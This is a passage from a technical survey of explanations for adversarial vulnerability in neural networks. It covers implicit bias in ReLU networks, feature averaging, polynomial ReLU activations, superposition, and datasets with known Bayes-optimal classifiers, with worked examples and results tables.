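$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

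On such data a robust network exists. A network with one thresholded neuron per example classifies all of them correctly, and flipping any of its answers takes a change whose length is a constant fraction of √d. But at every KKT point of the margin problem there is a single vector

$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i,\qquad \|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2m}}\right),$$

such that subtracting *z* flips every positive example and adding *z* flips every negative one. If the points are almost exactly orthogonal and there are about as many as dimensions, *z* has a constant length however large *d* becomes. If they are random points on the sphere, the theorem allows roughly √d of them, and the length of *z* grows like *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors.

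The proof tracks the network's output as the attacker subtracts *z* from a positive example. The bound on *m* forces every training example to have *q* exactly equal to 1, so the output starts at 1. For each neuron that raises the output, the weights include positive examples with a plus sign and negative examples with a minus sign. These weights therefore point partly along *z*, and subtracting *z* can only lower the neuron's input. The signs are reversed for neurons that lower the output, so their inputs all rise. Some of these neurons may be inactive at the start, but the KKT conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be. The first part of *z* brings them to the edge of activation, and the rest increases their activations. Because the network must output −1 on the negative examples, these neurons' weights cannot all be tiny, and the increase is large enough to lower the network's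 output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or less.

The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, provided training reaches a small loss. The vector *z* depends only on the training set, so it works against every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow might reach on that set. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer between networks by patterns in the data that predict the label, but the theorem of Vardi and colleagues does not require the labels to be related to the inputs. Vardi and colleagues drew the labels at random in their experiments, so nothing in the data could predict the label of a new input, yet the trained networks still shared a fragile direction.

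Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with more points than the theorem covers. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on up to *d*<sup>1.5</sup> random points in *d* dimensions, with *d* between 100 and 1,000, until the loss fell below 10<sup>−30</sup>. On at least 92% of the points, the network's output was within 10% of its smallest output. Moving those points along a single direction, by a distance well below √*d*, flipped the network's classification of all of them. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

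The theorem still has two limitations. It concerns perturbations of the training points, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new inputs. It also requires fewer training points than dimensions, so the high dimension itself might be responsible for the fragility.

### Clusters, and inputs the network has not seen

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limitations by replacing single points with clusters. Each input comes from one of *k* Gaussian clouds, chosen at random, and each cloud belongs to one class. The centres have length √d, and the noise has standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. If *p* is now the largest inner product between two centres, the assumption is

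$$k\left(p+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\right)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}.$$

The clusters must be nearly orthogonal, and there can't be too many of them. The training set needs at least *k* ln² *d* examples, enough to include every cluster, and can be much larger than the dimension *d*.

With high probability over the training set, every KKT point then classifies almost all new inputs correctly, even if the network has far more weights than examples. The implicit bias thus prevents overfitting. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single vector of length O(√(d/k)), proportional to the sum of the class +1 centres minus the sum of the class −1 centres, flips the network's output on almost all new inputs. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster is just as accurate and, with high probability, withstands any input change of length up to √d/8. The gap in robustness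 widens as the number of clusters grows.

A different learner can be robust on the same data without losing accuracy. When the noise is small enough for each cluster to fit inside a ball of constant radius, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also accurate on new inputs. Frei and colleagues note that flipping its answer takes a change to the input proportional to √d. Because the data are the same, the difference in robustness can be attributed to the learner.

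They also explain that clustered data suit this question because the classes are well separated. If examples of opposite classes lie close together, no robust classifier exists, so the training method can't be at fault.

### Feature averaging

The results about KKT points do not establish what the trained network looks like. They also describe the limit of infinite training. Gradient methods may approach that limit very slowly, with an error that shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the training time. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead follows gradient descent step by step from small random starting weights.

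Their data are clusters with exactly orthogonal centres μ<sub>1</sub>, …, μ<sub>k</sub> of length √d, a noise standard deviation of 1 per coordinate, and a comparable number of clusters in each class. The network has two layers, with equal numbers of neurons voting for each class. For simplicity, they fix the second-layer weights and train only the first layer, with the logistic loss. They prove that after a finite number of steps, with probability close to 1, the weights of every neuron voting for class +1 are close to a common multiple of

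$$\sum_{j\ \text{in class}\ +1}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

and that the same holds for class −1 with its own centres. The thresholds stay close to zero. No neuron specializes in a cluster, so a network with many neurons ends up computing almost the same function as one with two. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging, treating each cluster centre as a feature. The network classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly, and nearly none under perturbations of a length on the order of √(d/k).

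These conclusions need stronger conditions than the KKT results. The dimension must grow at least as fast as *k*<sup>10</sup> and the number of training examples at least as fast as *k*<sup>7</sup>, and the starting weights must be very small. Li and colleagues say they chose these conditions for the calculation and that they are not the tightest possible. They saw the same averaging in a simulation with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, which is far outside the stated range.

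They also looked for averaging on photographs, using a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, already trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its last layer with a small two-layer ReLU network and trained only the new part to separate the first five classes from the other five. The neurons that pushed the output toward one group had weights about equally aligned with the average activations of each of that group's five classes. When they trained the new part on the original ten labels instead, each neuron aligned mainly with one class. This is evidence that averaging occurs outside artificial data, though the pretrained layers had probably already arranged the photographs into clusters.

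### The example with 100 clusters

The difference between averaging and specializing can be calculated exactly at the cluster centres. Take *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 100 orthogonal centres of length √d = 100, with 50 in each class. For an input *x*, define its share of cluster *j* as

$$a_j(x)=\frac{\mu_j\cdot x}{d}.$$

At the centre of cluster *j*, this share is 1 and all the others are 0. Changing one share by *a* requires moving the input a distance of *a*√d. Because the centres are orthogonal, changes to different shares combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so changing *n* shares by *a* each requires moving the input a distance of *a*√(nd).

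**Averaging.** The network outputs the sum of the class +1 shares minus the sum of the class −1 shares, with each sum replaced by zero if it is negative. At the centre of a positive cluster the output is 1 − 0 = 1. An attacker lowers every positive share by *a* and raises every negative share by *a*. The positive sum becomes 1 − 50*a* and the negative sum 50*a*, so the output is 1 − 100*a*, or 1 − *ka* in general. It reaches zero at *a* = 1/*k*. The distance moved is

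$$\frac1k\sqrt{kd}=\sqrt{\frac dk}=10 .$$

No shorter change works, because the output never falls by more than √(k/d) = 0.1 per unit of distance.

The attacker has changed every share by only 0.01. Random noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate also changes each share by about 0.01, although its total length is about 100. But the random changes mostly cancel when the network adds them up, so they shift the output by only about 0.1. The attacker's changes all shift the output in the same direction, by a total of 1. The network can therefore classify noisy inputs almost perfectly and still fail under a perturbation a tenth as long as the noise.

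**One neuron per cluster.** Let neuron *j* output its share minus ¼ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and count it for or against according to its class. At the centre of a positive cluster, the output is ¾. Small increases in the opposing shares now do nothing, because each has to pass ¼ before its neuron responds. Suppose an attacker lowers the cluster's own share by *a* and raises *n* opposing shares by *a*. Equal changes are the cheapest, because each affects the output at the same rate once the neurons are active. The output reaches zero when

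$$\tfrac34-a=n\left(a-\tfrac14\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{n+3}{4(n+1)},$$

and the distance moved is

$$a\sqrt{(n+1)d}=\frac{n+3}{4\sqrt{n+1}}\,\sqrt d .$$

The distance is √(d/2), or about 71, for one opposing cluster (*n* = 1), 72 for two, 75 for three and 186 for all fifty. Switching off only the cluster's own neuron takes a distance of 75. The network therefore withstands perturbations up to a distance of about 71.

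No classifier can do better at every centre. Two centres of opposite classes are √(2d), or about 141, apart, so the point halfway between them is about 71 from each. Whichever label a classifier gives that point, it is wrong for one of the two centres.

The threshold is essential because without it the attacker can again use all the opposing neurons at once, and a perturbation of size √(2d/(k + 2)), or about 14, flips the output of a network with one neuron per cluster. The table also shows how large the weights must be for the network to output +1 or −1 at every cluster centre, with each neuron's size divided evenly between its layers.

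| Network | Sum of squared weights | Distance at which the answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, each averaging a class | 0.28 | 10 |
| One neuron per cluster, no threshold | 2.0 | 14 |
| One neuron per cluster, threshold ¼ | 67 | 71 |

The most robust network needs a sum of squared weights more than 200 times that of the averaging network, so its normalized margin is far smaller. Most of the difference comes from its thresholds, which multiply a constant input of 1 while the data have length 100. If that constant were also 100, the robust network's sum would fall to about 2.7, still about ten times that of the averaging network. A preference for small weights therefore favours the averaging network.

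The theorems do not cover this example, which is only an illustration. With these values of *d* and *k*, the condition of Frei and colleagues holds only if the noise standard deviation is below about 0.0024 per coordinate, and the condition of Li and colleagues requires a much higher dimension. The calculation needs neither condition because it concerns two given networks, and the theorems only establish which one training reaches.

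### Replacing the ReLU

ReLU networks can represent the robust solution, but gradient training does not find it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, asked whether a different activation, the function that a neuron applies to its weighted sum, would change the outcome. They proposed the polynomial ReLU, or pReLU:

$$N_p(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}} .$$

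With *p* = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU network without thresholds. For an input of length 1, a larger *p* multiplies the ordinary ReLU response by (cos *θ*)^(*p* − 1), where *θ* is the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With *p* = 3, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the ordinary ReLU response.

This changes which solution training reaches. When the weights start very small, gradient flow first rotates each neuron's weight vector with little change in length, then lengthens it. Min and Vidal analysed the rotation phase for training data containing only the cluster centres, scaled to length 1. A neuron that pushes the output towards class +1 turns towards a weighted sum of the centres that activate it, with positive centres added and negative ones subtracted. Each centre's coefficient is proportional to the cosine of its angle with the neuron, raised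 to the power *p* − 1.

Suppose a neuron lies in the plane spanned by two positive centres, A and B, and its cosines with them are 0.8 and 0.6. With *p* = 1, both centres get equal weight, so the neuron turns towards the direction halfway between them, which is feature averaging. With *p* = 3, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36. Their ratio is 1.78, higher than the neuron's present ratio of 1.33 (0.8 to 0.6), so the neuron turns towards A and the imbalance grows. With *p* = 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, which match the neuron's present direction, so it does not turn. A neuron in this plane therefore specializes only when *p* is above 2.

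The power also acts as a threshold once the neurons have specialized. Cubing a share of 0.01 leaves one millionth, so many tiny increases no longer add up to a large effect. Suppose an attacker lowers the share of the input's own cluster from 1 to 1 − *t* and raises the opposing shares from 0 to *s*<sub>j</sub>. To flip the answer, the sum of the *s*<sub>j</sub><sup>p</sup> has to reach (1 − *t*)<sup>p</sup>. For *p* ≥ 2, this requires the square root of the sum of the *s*<sub>j</sub>² to be at least 1 − *t*. The squared length of the perturbation, in units of *d*, is then at least *t*² + (1 − *t*)², which is at least ½. The attacker therefore has to move at least √(d/2), whether the perturbation uses one opposing cluster or fifty.

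Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights reaches the averaging network when *p* = 1 and the specialized network when *p* is 3 or somewhat more. Their simulations with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions matched both predictions. Li and colleagues later proved the *p* = 1 (ReLU) part in their setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved the other part for any *p* above 2, for the same kind of clustered data, drawn from a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). If the noise is small, gradient flow on clean data comes close to the specialized network, and the trained network withstands perturbations almost as large as the limit of √(d/2).

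They also showed that the Bayes-optimal classifier for these data is almost exactly the rule that labels each input by its nearest cluster centre, and that this classifier also nearly reaches the limit. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict on these data, whereas in the two-cloud example of Ilyas and colleagues the most accurate classifier was fragile.

The proof also has restrictive conditions. It uses the squared loss instead of a classification loss, and it requires starting weights whose size shrinks like α<sup>8k</sup>, where k is the number of clusters and α is the typical length of the noise when the centres have length 1. With α = 0.1 and 20 clusters, that size is about 10<sup>−160</sup>. Every cluster must also have at least one neuron that starts clearly closer to it than to any other cluster of its class. Random starting weights in high dimensions do not satisfy this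 because they are almost orthogonal to every centre. Min and Vidal report that training from random weights still reached the robust classifier in their experiments.

Small starting weights also matter because the data lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the input. Large starting weights in the remaining directions would survive training, as with the tilted boundary, and leave the network open to attack in those directions.

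### Experiments with the polynomial ReLU

Min and Vidal tested whether other changes to the network would work as well as pReLU, using data from 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A pReLU network with *p* = 3 came close to the best possible robustness. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network fell far short of it, and so did a four-layer network, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier.

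Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks of 500 neurons on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using ordinary starting weights and the common optimizer Adam. The table gives accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Test | ReLU (*p* = 1) | *p* = 2 | *p* = 3 | *p* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Largest change per pixel 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
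| Largest change per pixel 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| Euclidean radius 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Euclidean radius 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

The gain is large, and clean accuracy barely drops. But the attack that Min and Vidal describe for MNIST follows the network's gradients, and raising the activation to a power changes those gradients, so an attack that does not use them would be a useful check. The mechanism in the proofs also doesn't fully explain the gain. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones, the neurons did not align with individual digits, and they say there is no reason to expect such alignment because MNIST doesn't satisfy their assumptions. They suggest instead that a higher power keeps the hidden activations more varied within each class. The improvement at *p* = 2, where the analysis of a neuron's direction predicts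 no specialization, also suggests that something else contributes.

A further test used photographs from Caltech256, with its 256 object classes merged into ten arbitrary groups. A two-layer network learned to classify the photographs from the output of a fixed 152-layer network trained on ImageNet. Clean accuracy and robustness improved as *p* increased.

### Where the blame falls

On the clustered data, gradient flow produces a fragile network with the ReLU and a nearly optimal one with the polynomial ReLU, so gradient training alone is not enough to cause the fragility. The ReLU alone is not enough either, since a ReLU network with the right thresholds is robust. The fragility comes from combining the two, because a ReLU neuron gives equal weight to every cluster that activates it and gradient training then does not separate them. The activation and the training method are both part of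 the learner, so this is strong evidence that the learner can cause non-robustness when the data do not force it.

In defense of the data view, these datasets do contain a useful non-robust feature. In the example with 100 clusters, the sum of the positive shares minus the sum of the negative shares predicts the label almost perfectly, with a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. A perturbation of length 20 reverses its sign. An averaging network uses this feature, so its adversarial examples fit the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. But the nearest-cluster rule is at least as accurate and far more robust, so the presence of the feature doesn't explain why a network relies on it. The random labels of Vardi and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the data view, because no feature of those inputs predicts the label of a new one.

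How much averaging reduces robustness still depends on the data. In 10,000 dimensions, a perturbation of size about 3 is enough to change an averaging network's prediction if the data have 1,000 clusters. The required size rises to 10 with 100 clusters and 32 with 10 clusters. With only two clusters, one for each class, it is 71, the most any classifier can achieve, so averaging does no harm.

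## A third account: networks that represent more features than they have dimensions

On the clustered data, training produced fragile networks even though the input had far more dimensions than there were clusters. A third account concerns networks with fewer dimensions than features to represent. A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than *n* features of its input if their directions overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition and show that small networks learn to do it.

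In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout, that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. This definition is narrower than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who count any function of the input as a feature.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features with strengths *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>. Their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

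$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The layer holds the sum *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>*v*<sub>3</sub>. To read feature 1, the next layer takes the inner product of *h* with *v*<sub>1</sub>. The inner product of any two of the directions is −½, so

$$v_1\cdot h = x_1-\tfrac12 x_2-\tfrac12 x_3 .$$

The last two terms are interference. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the network recovers all three features without error. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

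An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary inputs rarely contain. Suppose the network answers "class A" when the reading of feature 1 is above 0.5, and the input has strengths (1, 0, 0). Raising features 2 and 3 by 0.2 each lowers the reading from 1 to 0.8. Raising them by 0.5 each lowers it to the threshold, although feature 1 hasn't changed. The shortest attack lowers feature 1 by 0.33 and raises the other two by 0.17, a change of length 0.41. With three dimensions, the directions could be at right angles, and the attacker would have to lower feature 1 by 0.5.

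Each feature would need a change of 0.5 to cross the threshold if it had its own dimension. The features are fragile because their directions overlap, and they become more fragile as more of them share the same dimensions. If *M* directions of length 1 are spread evenly over *m* dimensions, a perturbation of length 1 can shift one reading by up to √(M/m). With 100 features in 20 dimensions that is 2.24, so a perturbation of length 0.22 is enough. Overlap helps an attacker much more when the only limit is on the change to each feature, because all the small overlaps add up. If the typical overlap is 0.16, changing each of the 100 features by 0.03 is enough.

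### Turning superposition up and down

Elhage and colleagues tested this in a toy model. Each input is a list of features, and each feature has a set probability of being zero and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller hidden layer and is trained to reconstruct it with a ReLU output. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions in the hidden layer forming a pentagon.

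They then attacked models trained at different sparsity levels, with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient attacks worked badly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were almost always at zero and gave no gradient, so Elhage and colleagues calculated the best attack on each feature directly. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This is expected from the geometry above, because the squared shift in a reading grows as *M*/*m*. They were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because compelling explanations that don't involve it already existed.

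Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their evidence is a theoretical argument that superposition could explain the known facts about them, two experiments on toy models, and measurements on an image network. In the first toy experiment, they trained 30 models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying only the sparsity. Vulnerability rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. It also rose under a gradient attack, except for a dip where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

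Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to test the models. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and give the attacker fewer ways to attack.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks that compress an input into *m* dimensions and then score *k* classes. They kept *m* fixed and varied *k*, the number of classes sharing those dimensions. Changing *k* also changes the inputs, because each class has its own group of input numbers, but the correct label can still be calculated because it is always the class whose numbers have the largest sum. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label.

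When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table gives robust accuracy at a radius of 0.2 as the classes become more crowded.

| Width of the hidden layer | One class per dimension | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
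| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

This is good evidence that superposition is enough to make a network fragile. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that, and they say explicitly that a network can be fragile without it.

### Predicting the attack and its transfer

If overlap causes the fragility, the directions that a network has learned should predict which perturbations work. In the linear network of Stevinson and colleagues, the hidden layer is *h* = *W*<sub>e</sub>*x* and the score of class *c* is *w*<sub>c</sub> · *h*. A perturbation δ raises the score of a target class *t* relative to the correct class *s* by

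$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e\,\delta .$$

For a given Euclidean length, the perturbation that produces the largest increase points along *W*<sub>e</sub><sup>⊤</sup>(*w*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>s</sub>). The trained networks store and read each class along roughly the same direction, so the attack changes each class's input in proportion to the overlap between its direction and *w*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>s</sub>.

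Stevinson and colleagues give an example of two networks that each represent three classes in two dimensions. In both networks, class 1 has direction (1, 0) and class 2 has direction (0, 1). Class 3 has direction (0.71, 0.71) in network A and (0.71, −0.71) in network B. To turn class 1 into class 2, the best attack on network A changes the three inputs in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. On network B the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41, so the attacker also lowers the evidence for class 3, although the switch is between classes 1 and 2. The attack designed for A has about 71% of the effect on B that B's own best attack has. Both networks have the same number of classes and dimensions, so those numbers alone don't determine the best attack.

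The perturbations that gradient attacks found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, compared with about zero for random directions. This is a weak test, because in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is the predicted direction. The similarity was just as high with a ReLU added to the output. An attack that used the network's scores but not its gradients matched the prediction less well, with a similarity of 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

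In a more informative experiment, on transfer, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights to represent seven classes in two dimensions, and varied which classes tended to be active together. Networks tend to arrange features to reduce interference between those that often occur together, so stronger correlations in the data leave fewer possible arrangements.

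| Correlations in the training data | Attacks that transfer to another network |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | 33% |
| All classes linked in a ring, neighbours active together | 98% |

They also proved that if one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the best attacks on the two are identical. These results complicate the data view's explanation of transfer, because every network in the toy task has access to the same evidence for every class, yet attacks transfer only when the networks arrange the classes similarly. But these networks all share one architecture, so the experiment doesn't show why attacks transfer between different architectures.

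### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on four image datasets. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output and varied its width. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the perturbation pushed the image towards each class with the strength predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. They left out the original and target classes, which would have matched anyway. The results for CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, were as follows.

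| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation of predicted and actual push | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that real attacks use the overlaps when the layer is narrow. For instance, a perturbation that changes a truck into a car also raises the score for ships and lowers the score for horses.

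The last column is evidence against this overlap being the main cause. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the average overlap between class directions was only 0.12, compared with 0.61 at width 2, yet the network was almost as fragile. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably cite the flat robust accuracy as evidence that fragility isn't simply a result of low capacity. But it also means that overlap in the last layer explains what form the attacks take better than why they exist. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, where nobody knows in advance what the features are.

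### What adversarial training does to the number of features

If superposition causes fragility, making a network robust should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced it in their toy model, though removing it completely required training on attacks with a norm 80% of the input's. Gorton and Lewis trained toy models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs and found that these models represented fewer features per dimension than standard models at the same sparsity. In the pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the standard model as in the robust one.

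Gorton and Lewis looked for the same effect in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. Because the true features of such a network are unknown, they used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They know of no other explanation, but one possibility is that a robust network's activations vary in simpler ways, which would make them easier to rebuild however much the features overlap. They also found that a multi-step attack raised the number of active dictionary entries per image in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the interference account predicts, while a single-step attack barely changed it.

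Elimadi (2026) connects this to the data view in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, arguing that adversarial training makes a network stop representing non-robust features, so fewer features have to share the same dimensions. He built a toy dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tried, while standard models dropped none at the two highest levels. But the attacks had a length of about 1, roughly five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the design almost guaranteed that adversarially trained models would drop the weak features. If the same thing happens in real networks, reduced superposition could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

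The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, but then calculate the share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the total activation that each dictionary entry accounts for. The number of effective features is

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .$$

Four entries with equal shares give *F* = 4. If one entry has 97% and the other three have 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features have to overlap. In toy models where the true value was known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94.

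Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained fully connected, convolutional and ResNet-18 networks at several attack strengths. The number of effective features didn't always fall:

- On tasks with two classes it rose to as much as twice the starting value, while on tasks with ten classes it fell by up to 60%.
- Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features at every level of difficulty, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes.
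- In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. The late gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those short of capacity do so by dropping them. Some results don't fit this neatly. In tasks with three classes, for example, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it. The counts also depend on how the autoencoder is trained, so they recommend using the counts only for comparisons.

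Neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Elimadi responds to this result, but they could reply in two ways. First, a network with spare neurons can add features without making them overlap, so a rise in the number of features doesn't show that it exceeded the number of neurons. Second, Gorton and Lewis found that models with the same amount of superposition could differ in robustness, and suggested that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others. Adversarial training could therefore add features while arranging them in a less vulnerable way. This would reconcile the account with the result but make the account harder to test, because the number of features would no longer predict robustness. The ResNet results may not conflict with the account either. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a ResNet18 trained on it is probably short of capacity, and in that case the findings of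 Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training would reduce the number of features.

### How the account divides the blame

On this account, the data determine how many features are worth representing, how sparse they are and which ones occur together. The architecture determines how many dimensions are available, and training determines which features are represented and how they are arranged. Toy models give evidence on each part. Making the data sparser creates superposition without any change to the architecture, a layer with as many dimensions as classes has no superposition, and adversarial training reduces superposition when the data and architecture are fixed.

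The division is only approximate. Strong correlations in the data largely fix the arrangement of features, and the random starting weights matter mainly when the correlations are weak. Training can also reduce the number of dimensions in use. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the last layer fell from 29 to 6, out of 384 available, and the correlation between predicted and actual attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

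Superposition and the algorithm view also imply different remedies. In the toy model, superposition gives the lowest loss even with unlimited sparse data, so neither more examples nor a better optimizer for the same loss would remove it. To be robust, the network must either represent fewer features or be larger. For nearly orthogonal data, by contrast, the proofs of fragility hold at any width, so a larger network trained the same way wouldn't help.

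## Datasets on which a robust classifier is known to exist

If an accurate and robust classifier exists for some data and standard training still produces a fragile network, the data alone can't explain the fragility. This happens with the clustered data in the proofs about two-layer networks, but those data are artificial and the networks are shallow. It is harder to tell whether a robust classifier exists for photographs because nobody knows their distribution, so researchers have either generated realistic images from a known distribution or measured how far apart the classes in real datasets are.

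Even when a robust classifier is known to exist, a learner may fail to find it for lack of data or computation, the two obstacles that Bubeck and colleagues studied. The evidence that the learner is at fault is much stronger if another practical learner finds a robust classifier from the same data.

### Faces and digits from a known distribution

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) built image datasets for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier. They started from MNIST and CelebA, which contains face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". For each task, they split the images into two classes, fitted a probability distribution to each class, and drew new training and test images from these distributions. They could compute the probability of any image under both distributions, so they could calculate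 the optimal classifier, which chooses the class that makes the image more probable.

Each distribution is a mixture of factor analyzers. A single factor analyzer generates an image as

$$x=\mu+Az+\eta ,$$

where μ is an average image, *z* is a short list of random numbers, *A* converts those numbers into changes across the whole image, and η is faint noise added to each pixel separately. If *z* has ten entries, the images lie close to a flat ten-dimensional sheet in pixel space. A mixture combines many such sheets, which together can follow a curved surface. Richardson and Weiss used ten entries for faces and six for digits, with one sheet per 1,000 face images and 25 sheets per digit class.

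This gave 12 face tasks and three digit tasks (0 against 6, 2 against 7, and 4 against 5). The best classifier was close to 100% accurate on all of them.

### When the best classifier is itself robust

Whether the best classifier is robust depends on how the noise differs between the classes. In what Richardson and Weiss call the symmetric case, the noise is tiny and equal everywhere, and the sheets all stretch by the same amounts. The best classifier then labels an image by the nearest sheet. An image of class 1 is almost on its own sheet and at least *d* from any sheet of class 2. After a change of length *s*, it is at most about *s* from its own sheet and still at least *d* − *s* from any sheet of class 2, so its label can't change until *s* reaches about *d*/2, regardless of the number of pixels.

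In the asymmetric case, one class barely varies in some direction while the other varies widely. For example, suppose both classes average zero in one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. The best classifier chooses class 1 only between −0.030 and 0.030. It is 98.7% accurate, but an attacker can make it misclassify any correctly classified input of class 1 with a change of 0.030 or less. Richardson and Weiss proved a similar result for discrete features. If a feature almost always has one value in class 1, and class 2 allows every combination of values, changing that feature by one step is enough to change the best classifier's answer.

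Some good classifiers can be robust even when the best one is fragile. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that the best classifier under attack may differ considerably from the Bayes-optimal one. In the example, an attacker with a radius of 0.1 cuts the best classifier's accuracy from 98.7% to about 45%. Moving the boundaries out to ±0.13 lowers clean accuracy to 94.8% but raises robust accuracy to about 91%. A loss of a few points is unavoidable on this data, but a learner that optimizes only clean accuracy loses much more under attack.

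Richardson and Weiss made both versions of their datasets. For the symmetric version they set the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 in every component. For the asymmetric version they added one broad component to each class, with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred near the average image. They then measured the average Euclidean length of the change needed to flip the best classifier's answer:

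| Task | Asymmetric data | Symmetric data |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Smiling or not | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

On the face images, changes smaller than 1.5 are almost invisible, while changes of about 3 visibly alter the face. The theory also predicts the result for the symmetric male/female task. Its images are on average 6.2 from the nearest sheet of the other class, and half that distance is 3.1.

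### What trained classifiers learn from the symmetric images

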